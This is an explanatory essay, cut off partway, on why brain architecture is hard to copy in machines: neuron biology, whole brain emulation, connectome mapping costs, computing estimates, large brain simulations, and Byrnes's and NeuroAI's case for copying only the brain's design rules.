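# Why brain architecture is hard to copy in machines, and whether machines can redesign their own

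## What it means to copy a brain's architecture

The architecture of a nervous system is the fixed plan that determines which kinds of unit it contains, which of them can connect, and how each combines the signals it receives. It doesn't include the strengths of individual connections, which change with experience. Attempts to copy brain architecture in machines go back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device, either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could calculate. Their scheme is an ancestor of today's AI systems, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of the brain.

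After eighty years, researchers still disagree about how much of a brain a machine should contain and how to find out what to include. People cannot rebuild their own brains, but the architecture of an AI system is text that a person, or in principle another AI system, can edit.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that passes signals. Chemical messages from other neurons arrive mostly on its branching arms, the dendrites, and some push the cell towards firing while others hold it back. If the push towards firing is strong enough, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which runs down a long fibre called the axon. When the spike reaches the axon's far ends, it releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and act on the next cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. Some synapses affect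 the receiving cell strongly and others hardly at all, and much of learning consists of changing these strengths. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that pathways strengthen with use and weaken without it.

Trains of spikes also bring signals from the eyes and ears into the brain, and patterns of spikes drive the muscles, as the neuroscientist Randal Koene explains in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI (MIRI's *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014)).

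That outline leaves out a great deal of variety. Cobb describes a neuron in the maggot that responds when the body stretches too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the body stretches, so its signal is not simply on or off. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons and synapses respond for seconds to minutes, often across many cells at once. A brain can therefore behave differently from one minute to the next even when its wiring stays the same.

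The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a count of four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average for such men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five brains, from women aged 71 to 84, gave an average of 67 billion, with an estimated range of 61 to 73 billion for the true value, and Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), whose group had counted the women's brains, stood by the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, but pointed to the difficulty of post-mortem work and advised caution in using the number. The disagreement matters little for copying a brain, because no known method would work with 67 billion neurons but fail with 86 billion.

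The brain also contains glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons. For half a century, scientists thought it had a trillion of them, according to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). A newer counting method lowered that estimate sharply, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 84 billion non-neuronal cells of all kinds. A copy of the neurons alone would still leave out about half the brain's cells.

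Synapse totals are even less certain, because nobody counts synapses one by one. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health*, a review on another subject that gathers published estimates, gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The estimates it cites add up to a number near the bottom of that range, with about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, at about 7,000 per neuron, and another 10^13 in the cerebellar cortex. Individual cells also differ widely from the average. A single pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory cell of the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. The way the total is calculated is also open to dispute. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves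 the result because every synapse joins two cells. Halving is correct only if the count per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses.

### What people write and what training produces

An artificial neural network keeps only the outline of a biological one. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (an adjustable number that stands in for the strength of a synapse), adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. A common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

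Take a unit with three inputs, 1, 0.5 and 2, and the weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3. The sum is

(0.8 × 1) + (−1.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 2) = 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.8

which is positive, so the unit's output is 0.8. Raise the middle input from 0.5 to 2 and the sum drops to −1, which the nonlinearity turns into 0. The negative weight does the job of an inhibitory synapse. As for the nonlinearity, it looks like a trifle, but without it any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum and there would be no point in having more than one.

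If the right answer for the original inputs was 1, the output fell short by 0.2. A simple learning rule takes a tenth of the shortfall, multiplies it by the input on each connection, and adds the result to that connection's weight. The weights become 0.82, −1.19 and 0.34, and the output rises to 0.905. Training repeats this step many times over many examples. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a machine that predicted which side of a punched card the next hole would appear on, adjusted its weights in a similar way. In a network with many layers, it is hard to work out how much each weight contributed to the final error. Backpropagation, an algorithm that sends the error backwards through the layers, solved this problem in the 1980s. According to Quanta Magazine, it did not come directly from neuroscience.

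For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a programmer might specify 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), 100 units in a middle layer, and 10 outputs (one for each digit), with every unit connected to all those in the layer before. This is the network's architecture. The programmer also writes the learning rule and chooses the training data, in this case images labeled with the correct digits. Nobody writes the 79,400 weights (784 × 100 + 100 × 10), which start as random numbers and are adjusted by training. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, while the code for its architecture may still fit into a few hundred lines. A person can read that code in an afternoon and still have very little idea how the trained model works.

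A brain's architecture is hard to separate from what the animal has learned, because experience makes and removes synapses as well as changing their strengths. Individual neurons are also hard to match. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern artificial network needs between five and eight layers to reach the complexity of one biological neuron. And an artificial network is a set of calculations that can be moved from one chip to another, while no one has managed to transfer a brain in this way.

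### Three things that "copying" can mean

Copying a brain can mean copying one particular brain as it is now, including whatever its owner has learned. The fruit fly provides the best example so far. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the adult fly's brain from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Shiu co-wrote, the model has more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, and its wiring comes from a single female fly. It is an incomplete copy of that fly, because its builders had to assume how strongly each synapse acted and what her neurons were doing at the time.

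Copying can also mean reproducing the plan by which the brains of a whole species grow and learn. Such a copy would start without memories and acquire its own. Nobody has done this in full for any animal with a brain. The nearest large attempt is the Blue Brain Project, which modelled part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, the region that deals with touch. Its researchers placed 60 types of cell at the densities reported in experiments, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the density of synapses looked realistic. The latest major release has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its wiring is statistically typical of the species, though no rat ever had exactly that wiring. But the researchers started with full-grown cells, so the model leaves out how the cells grow, which a copy of the plan would have to include.

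The least ambitious way to copy a brain's architecture is to borrow a few of its principles. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that signals pass through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features, starting with lines. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in pictures, use a simplified version of this scheme. Their early layers detect edges, and later layers combine the edges into larger shapes such as ears and faces. The designers kept the layering and the local detectors but left out spikes and neuromodulators, and they let training find the weights.

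Strictly speaking, only the species plan is a copy of architecture. A finished model of a single fly would also include everything she had learned, while the convolutional network contains much less than the species plan. The difference matters in arguments about feasibility because preserving a person's memories requires copying that individual's brain, not just borrowing principles from brains, whereas a machine can sort photographs without any animal's memories.

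### Simulation, emulation and the level of detail

Copies also differ in what has to match. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt a distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), an early and influential plan for copying brains into software. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

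A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Many different brains could have written the same pages, and the model cannot tell which one did, however well it imitates the writer.

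Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level. A model that reproduces every spike, but none of the chemistry behind the spikes, is only a simulation of the chemistry. Researchers have to decide how detailed the copy should be, and that decision is partly a guess. Koene's "hunch" in the MIRI interview is that they can do most of the measuring at one level, with more detailed measurements in some places, for instance to tell apart the types of receptor at a synapse.

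According to the website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report, a minimal brain emulation must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, include different cell types, use at least point neurons (model cells with no spatial extent, which add up their input and fire), and run at the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these criteria is only a candidate, and only comparison with the animal can show how faithful it is. The criteria are also still changing. The threshold for a "whole brain" model is 95% of neurons on the website but 90% in the full text of the report. Shiu's fly model includes 127,400 of roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%.

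An older way to ask what a copy has to preserve comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, by what algorithm, and in what hardware. A cash register, his example, does addition because that is the right way to total a bill. Its algorithm might be the one taught in school, adding digits from the right and carrying, and its hardware might be toothed wheels or transistors. Each level only loosely constrains the one below it, since many algorithms can add and many kinds of machine can run any of them.

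What an engineer needs to know to copy a brain depends on which of Marr's levels they want to copy. If they reproduce the hardware closely enough, they also reproduce the algorithm, even if they don't understand it. To run the algorithm on different hardware, they first have to discover it by finding out which features of living tissue belong to the algorithm and which are only the way cells carry it out. If they only want the computation, such as recognising a face, they can use any algorithm that works.

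There are three views on how much of the brain to copy. The first is that copying it in detail is safest, because nobody yet knows which details can be left out. The second is to copy only the design rules, such as the learning rules, the broad layout, and the division into kinds of cell. The third is not to copy the brain at all, and recent history supports it. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that many of the advances behind AI's success diverged from neuroscience, and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are strikingly unlike brains, with no internal dynamics or ability to tell time. The three views differ largely over factual questions. Does a wiring diagram determine what a brain does? Can a copy do without the brain's capacity to change itself, and if not, how much harder does that make the job? How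 much of the adult wiring do the genome and development lay down in advance? Are trained networks any easier to understand than brains? The last question also affects whether a machine could redesign its own architecture, since a machine that doesn't understand its current design would have to work by trial and error.

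## The case for copying the brain in detail

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes how researchers would scan a particular brain, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues assessed the same project in 2025. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, had the related goal of building brain tissue in software, starting from single cells. All of them think researchers can copy a working brain before they understand how it works.

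### Copying without understanding

Programmers do something similar when they write an emulator, a program that lets a new computer run software made for an old one. They have to know what each instruction of the old processor does, but not how the old software works, and they can ignore the voltages inside the old chips. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to brains. An emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and a set of local update rules, which specify how each part changes from one moment to the next. The brain's larger abilities should then appear without further work. Suppose neurons firing in rhythm help a brain combine the parts of a concept, and the rhythm comes from the properties of the neurons and their connections. A correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if nobody on the project knew it mattered.

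Proponents of copying the brain in detail accept that the project requires some understanding of it. Researchers need theories of cells and synapses to decide what to measure, and they need to know something about higher functions to tell whether the finished model works. If the argument is right, they don't need to explain how the parts add up to intelligence. But the comparison with computers makes the task look a little easier than it is, because engineers designed the old processor and wrote a manual for it, while neuroscientists have to work out a neuron's update rules by experiment.

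The argument also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small details affect the large scale only through a few summary quantities. A physicist can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, but nobody can predict turbulent flow without modelling both small and large eddies, because the small ones alter the large ones. If the brain has scale separation, a simple summary can replace the real chemistry below some level of detail. For example, a synapse might need only a rule for how it passes on signals and changes strength. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

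Nobody knows where the cut-off lies, or whether there is one. The roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons could influence a sensory decision, so a model that tracks only averages over large groups of cells may leave out too much. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose a level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, while two others thought the first emulations might have to model cells down to their protein complexes.

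This uncertainty is also the best reason for copying in detail. If a rough model fails, its builders can't tell which of the missing features it needed. If a very detailed model worked, they could remove one feature at a time, see when the behaviour changed, and leave the features that didn't matter out of later copies. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this "detail-first" strategy for the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, where researchers could collect every sort of data from the same animal. It is a good plan, but it requires a detailed model that works, and nobody has one yet.

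### From a living brain to a running model

The first step is to record activity while the animal is alive. In calcium imaging, the neurons contain a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium enters a firing cell, and a microscope films the flashes. The method can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but usually at only 1 to 30 frames a second. Even at the fastest of these rates, each frame lasts 33 milliseconds, long enough to hide several one-millisecond spikes. Electrodes detect each spike, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Passive recording can't provide the same evidence of cause and effect as intervening, so researchers can also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch cells on or off and watch which others react.

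The animal then dies, and technicians use chemicals to fix its brain's structure in place. In the usual method, they cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The slices have to be this thin because the finest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Expansion microscopy makes the imaging easier by soaking the tissue in a polymer that swells. If the tissue grows to twenty times its original width, a 50-nanometre axon becomes a micrometre wide, wide enough to see under an ordinary light microscope.

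Software next lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. A millimetre of tissue cut at 40 nanometres makes 25,000 slices, so the software has many chances to lose a thin branch or join it to the wrong cell. One wrong join can merge two neurons and all their connections. People therefore proofread the result, and in large brains this has been the most expensive step. The largest human sample mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of them by the time of the 2025 report.

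A finished wiring diagram leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells well but reveal little about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it or which ion channels (the pores that carry electric current) sit in the membrane. Researchers have to add molecular labels to get this information, and these labels can stay in place when tissue is expanded for imaging.

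With the map and the recordings in hand, modellers choose equations for the neurons. One of the simplest treats each cell as a leaky container for voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + Σ w_j s_j

Here V is the cell's voltage, V_rest is its value at rest, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. Each s_j is the signal arriving at one synapse, and w_j is that synapse's strength. When V reaches a threshold, the model cell fires and V drops back. The modeller can read from the connectome which synapses belong in the sum, but not the values of τ, the threshold or the strengths. The modeller estimates these from molecular data where possible, and otherwise adjusts them until the model's activity matches the recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passive recordings often fit more than one set of values. One of the main disputes about this approach is whether the wiring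 itself can narrow them down.

The last step is to give the model a body, usually a virtual one, so that simulated senses can drive the neurons and the neurons can drive muscles. The modellers can then compare its behaviour with the animal's. Simulations of this kind already reproduce some basic behaviours of *C. elegans*. The body also needs surroundings, which are easier to simulate than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing world for all the human senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

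### The price of a map

The first *C. elegans* connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or roughly $5 million for the worm's 302 neurons. Faster microscopes and AI tracing have since brought the cost down to about $100 per neuron in larval zebrafish. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons in a larger brain gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to map. The last row of the table shows the cost per neuron at which a mouse map would total $100 million, which some advocates now think is possible.

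| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 (first worm map) | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 (larval zebrafish) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 (claimed route for the mouse) | $100 million | $123 billion |

The middle figure for the mouse agrees fairly well with an estimate published in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the 2025 report's co-authors, gives the details. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years. The total is about $100 to $300 per neuron, and proofreading accounts for more than 95% of it.

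If proofreading accounts for nearly all the cost, automating it would greatly reduce the price, as the advocates expect. The Asimov Press essay estimates that a mouse connectome would cost $100 million and take about five years, based on three recent advances. Expansion microscopy lets researchers use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Protein barcodes from the non-profit E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour under the microscope, so software can match up its scattered pieces. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

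The last figure allows a rough check. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, would take around 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of computer time, 170 copies of the program running day and night could finish in five years. If they are hours of human work, the job would need some 740 full-time proofreaders for five years, and the entire $100 million would pay each of them about $27,000 a year. In that case the barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining work. Zanichelli and colleagues claim more cautiously that the latest methods bring the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. Based on Wellcome's imaging estimate, the total for a mouse would then be $400 million to $600 million, still less than a tenth of the 2023 estimate.

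The human figures in the table are probably too low, because the work depends on the volume of tissue to scan as well as the number of cells. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but nearly 3,000 times the volume. If cost scales with volume, the claimed $100 million for a mouse becomes about $290 billion for a human, and $7 billion for a mouse becomes $20 trillion. Storage also grows with volume. A scan at 10-nanometre resolution would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human, though compression can shrink such files by up to 128 times.

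### How much computing a brain would need

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing power needed to model a human brain by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the calculations per part at each time step, and the number of time steps per second. Their estimates for the three levels of detail that most workshop participants favoured range from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second.

| What the model tracks | Number of parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | Published total |
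|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Also voltages and ion channels along each cell | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Also chemical concentrations | 10^18 (100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |

The factors in the first row multiply to 10^19, so the published total looks like an error. A compartment is a short stretch of a cell that the model treats as a single unit. The second row has the same number of parts as the first, but each part takes a hundred times as much calculation, and the time steps are ten times shorter because currents through ion channels change quickly. The third row has a thousand times as many parts. The range is wide because nobody knows which row's level of detail a copy of the brain needs, and we can't find out just by building a better computer. Following every molecule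 would raise the total to 10^43.

The roadmap also predicted when a million dollars would buy this much computing power. If supercomputers kept improving at their pace at the time, the dates would be 2019 for spikes and synapses, 2033 for voltages and 2044 for chemistry. A slower projection, based on ordinary computers, gave 2042, 2068 and 2087. The 2019 prediction has already proved wrong. The first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations a second on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

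For simple model neurons, memory may now be a bigger obstacle than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 operations a second, which a single top-end graphics chip can manage. But they also calculate that it would need between one and two terabytes of memory, and such a chip holds at most 0.288. If human neurons need no more memory each than mouse neurons, a human brain would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. The chips would also have to exchange spikes quickly enough to stay synchronized. The Allen Institute in Seattle, where one of the report's co-authors works, likewise expects a human brain emulation to occupy an entire data centre.

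### Simulations the size of a brain

Blue Brain had no wiring diagram, so it gave its model of rat cortex statistically typical connections. To model the cells, its researchers used patch clamping, which measures a cell membrane's electrical properties by pressing the tip of a tiny glass pipette against it. According to a founders' account in Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, modeling one neuron in 2005 took a powerful computer and a three-year PhD project. Ten years later, the project had modeled a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons.

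In the 2015 model, the neurons moved in and out of synchrony when the researchers changed the simulated calcium level, though nobody had programmed that behaviour. This is some evidence for the central claim, since the collective behaviour came from the parts. But the model included only a piece of cortex, so its activity couldn't be compared with a rat's behaviour. Its wiring was also typical rather than copied from one animal, so it couldn't show that a detailed copy would keep an animal's skills or memories.

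In 2009 Markram said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme he helped found, started in 2013. The next year several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and its leadership later changed. By the time it ended in 2023, the project mainly provided research tools and data, and it had not simulated a human brain in the sense Markram had promised. That year, *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2023) set out a future for neuroscience "at the intersection of technology and computing". The project's failure is stronger evidence against Markram's timetable than against copying the brain, because the project never had a human connectome to copy.

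Other groups have since reached human scale by simplifying their models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. According to Asimov Press, it ran 120 times slower than a real brain and simulated about five minutes of brain time, which would take around ten hours. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, far fewer than real neurons have. The model reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity and responded to visual input. Because the researchers had fitted the model to brain scans, its match with brain scans is weaker evidence than a match with data they hadn't used.

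Two more simulations show how far the hardware has come. Researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is about 2,600 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,400 in the largest mapped piece of mouse cortex, which has 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Another group has scaled a spiking network up to human size on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. Thomas Nowotny, a brain simulation researcher at the University of Sussex, replied that making a simulation as large as a brain isn't the same as simulating the brain. He is right about these runs, which test whether a computer can hold that many neurons and pass spikes between them fast enough. Any emulation would need that, but a network with invented connections would pass the same test.

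### What nobody can yet measure

Researchers need recordings of brain activity to fit an emulation's unknown values and check the result. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing single spikes. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, but too slowly to separate spikes. In mice, the largest recording covers a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain. Most of these recordings last only minutes or hours, and the animal's head often must be held still, so researchers see little of what the brain does during normal life. Chemical signals are even harder to follow because existing sensors detect only a few of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals in these brains.

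The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human* describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at the university. The review rates a brain model by how detailed and complete the measurements behind it are, and by how easily researchers can update them, rather than by how many neurons it contains. By this standard the Fudan network scores poorly despite its size. Zhang and her colleagues reserve the term "digital twin brain" for a model of one living person that keeps changing as new measurements arrive. This is a stricter aim than that of the 2008 roadmap, which called only for a copy of a brain at one moment. It also rules out the roadmap's main tool, electron microscopy, because it can't be used to scan a living person's brain.

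The review proposes combining methods. Electron microscopy would map small samples in full, statistical maps would fill in typical cell types and circuits elsewhere, and MRI would supply the individual's overall anatomy. Each layer trades detail for coverage, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The same article describes a 2025 model that used real-time electrical recordings from macaques to detect whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised. This is a step towards a model that tracks the brain it copies, though detecting wakefulness is far easier than following a thought. A person's memories would be hard to recover with the combined method, because they may depend on the specific synapses that the statistical maps replace with typical ones.

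Another recent project shows how much a coarse digital twin can leave undetermined. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains, each divided into just 90 regions. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated MRI signals matched the person's own. In a test on 2,018 of the participants, models fitted to the individual matched 12% better on average than a model fitted to the group. The fitted values also correlated modestly (0.266 on average) with the amount of grey matter in each region, which the researchers hadn't used for fitting. The models therefore captured something about individuals, but each region stands for a hundred million neurons or more, and many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same signal.

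The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University announced in November 2026, also relies on scanning living people. It will use money from private donors to build a predictive model of the human brain. The university hopes this will speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders, as Chan reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026). According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project will run ten rounds of experiments, each adding a different area of mental function to a single model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers scan them with a powerful MRI machine to see where activity occurs, and then with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic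 fields, to see how activity unfolds over time.

The two scans happen one after the other, so the model's builders will have to combine data on where activity occurs and when it occurs from different sessions. Neither scan can resolve single neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years, and it reports doubts about whether the model will be useful or even feasible. The model may still become very good at predicting scans. An earlier Stanford model, which Bai (2025) describes in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, learned from recordings of a mouse's visual cortex to predict how its neurons would respond to images. Both projects aim at prediction, so their models are simulations rather than emulations.

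Supporters of full emulation want to rely more on fixed tissue, because it can be imaged for as long as necessary, while recording from living tissue is limited. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to collect both wiring and activity in small animals, work out how activity follows from wiring, and use those rules to estimate the activity of mammalian brains from their structure. The Allen Institute estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains will take three to eight years and that a human one will probably take a few decades. The first estimate is short enough to allow a real test of the approach. If the rules that link structure to activity differ between a fish and a person, there is currently no other way to supply most of the values that a human emulation would need.

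## The case for copying the brain's design rules and leaving out the detail

A full emulation of a human brain requires measurements that nobody can make yet. Some researchers think a builder could skip most of them, copy the brain's learning rules, broad layout and basic drives, and write everything else as ordinary software. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has argued for this at length. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors have called for a similar research programme under the name NeuroAI.

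### Complicated parts, simple jobs

Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, concedes that nobody may ever understand every circuit in a brain. He expects neurons to exploit many physical quirks, because natural selection preserves whatever works. Artificial evolution can produce circuits that do the same. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used it to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit could tell two tones apart using only 37 logic gates, which should have been too few. It exploited physical quirks of the chip, and it behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

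A programmer can write a few lines of code that tell two tones apart without understanding how Thompson's circuit does it. Byrnes thinks the same is true of brains. A useful circuit must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, so a person should be able to work out what the circuit achieves and write a program that does the same. His example is a group of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm. Decades of research haven't fully explained how, but Byrnes can produce a rhythm with one line of Python. He is less confident about instincts. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 would have survived, but what it computes would have no tidy explanation.

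Byrnes thinks much of the remaining complexity is learned. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals no more useful than chance, like a network with random weights. This includes the cortex and the striatum (a deeper region involved in choosing actions), which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The genome supplies these regions with a learning algorithm, an initial layout and settings such as how fast each part learns, and a builder would need only those. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes compares this to training a convolutional network, which a programmer can do without being able to explain any of the weights.

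The other tenth, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem, because its reward signals shape what the rest of the brain learns. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a person's rewards social status, so similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills. A builder would therefore have to provide some drives. Byrnes thinks a machine would need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a pull towards human speech and technology, without which it might study the shapes of clouds forever. It wouldn't need hunger or the usual human social instincts, which some highly capable sociopaths lack. Leaving these out makes the job smaller, but it worries Byrnes, because the machine would have no human kindness unless somebody worked out how to add it.

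The list of drives could still be long. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, endorses Byrnes's division of the brain. Its writer proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce), each training a different part of the cortex. A builder might have to find many of these before the learning algorithm produced anything like human intelligence.

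The evidence for learning from scratch is suggestive, but the hypothesis is hard to test. Byrnes cites the psychologists Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. If a newborn shows a useful skill, it may come from the brainstem or from learning in the womb, and the hypothesis allows both. Researchers would have to find which part of the brain produces the skill and rule out earlier learning before it could count against the hypothesis.

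Even if the hypothesis is true, the job might still be large. Byrnes points out that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit his definition. His optimism therefore also depends on the claim that the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, with different settings in different places. As evidence, he notes that six-layer cortex changes gradually into three-layer cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms.

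### A compact algorithm still to be found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes bases a forecast on his belief that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He cites the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, as proof that such a core exists. Researchers have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what the cortex's layers do. Byrnes argues that none can be both right and complete, because someone could turn such a theory into a program that sees, talks and runs companies, and no such program exists. The brain's design also has to fit in a small genome and has changed little since our common ancestors with chimpanzees, yet it was enough for people to invent farming and rockets.

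From this, he guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a machine to human level from scratch. He also guesses that once the new approach produced anything impressive, it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. He thinks human-level AI of this kind is "probably 5–25 years" away.

The existence proof shows only that some algorithm can do what people do, not that the algorithm takes little computing to run or is easy to finish once someone has found the main idea. A top gaming chip performs around 10^14 operations a second, while Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the brain's spikes and synapses was 10^18. For Byrnes's guess to be right, the brain's useful algorithm must need about a ten-thousandth of the computing that this simulation would. That is possible, since a pocket calculator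 does sums with far less machinery than a person, but only if most of the brain's activity is overhead.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Foom and Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research. To explain why nobody has found the algorithm already, Byrnes points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers that has carried a million-dollar prize for years, and whose proof could turn out to be short. His forecast matters less if language models reach the same abilities first. He says they never will, but doesn't argue for this in that essay.

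### The NeuroAI programme

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022; journal version 2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, want to find the principles that all animals share and use them in machines. They propose an "embodied Turing test". A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial animal passes the embodied version if its behaviour matches that of the living species, so an artificial beaver would have to build dams, either as a robot or in a physics simulator.

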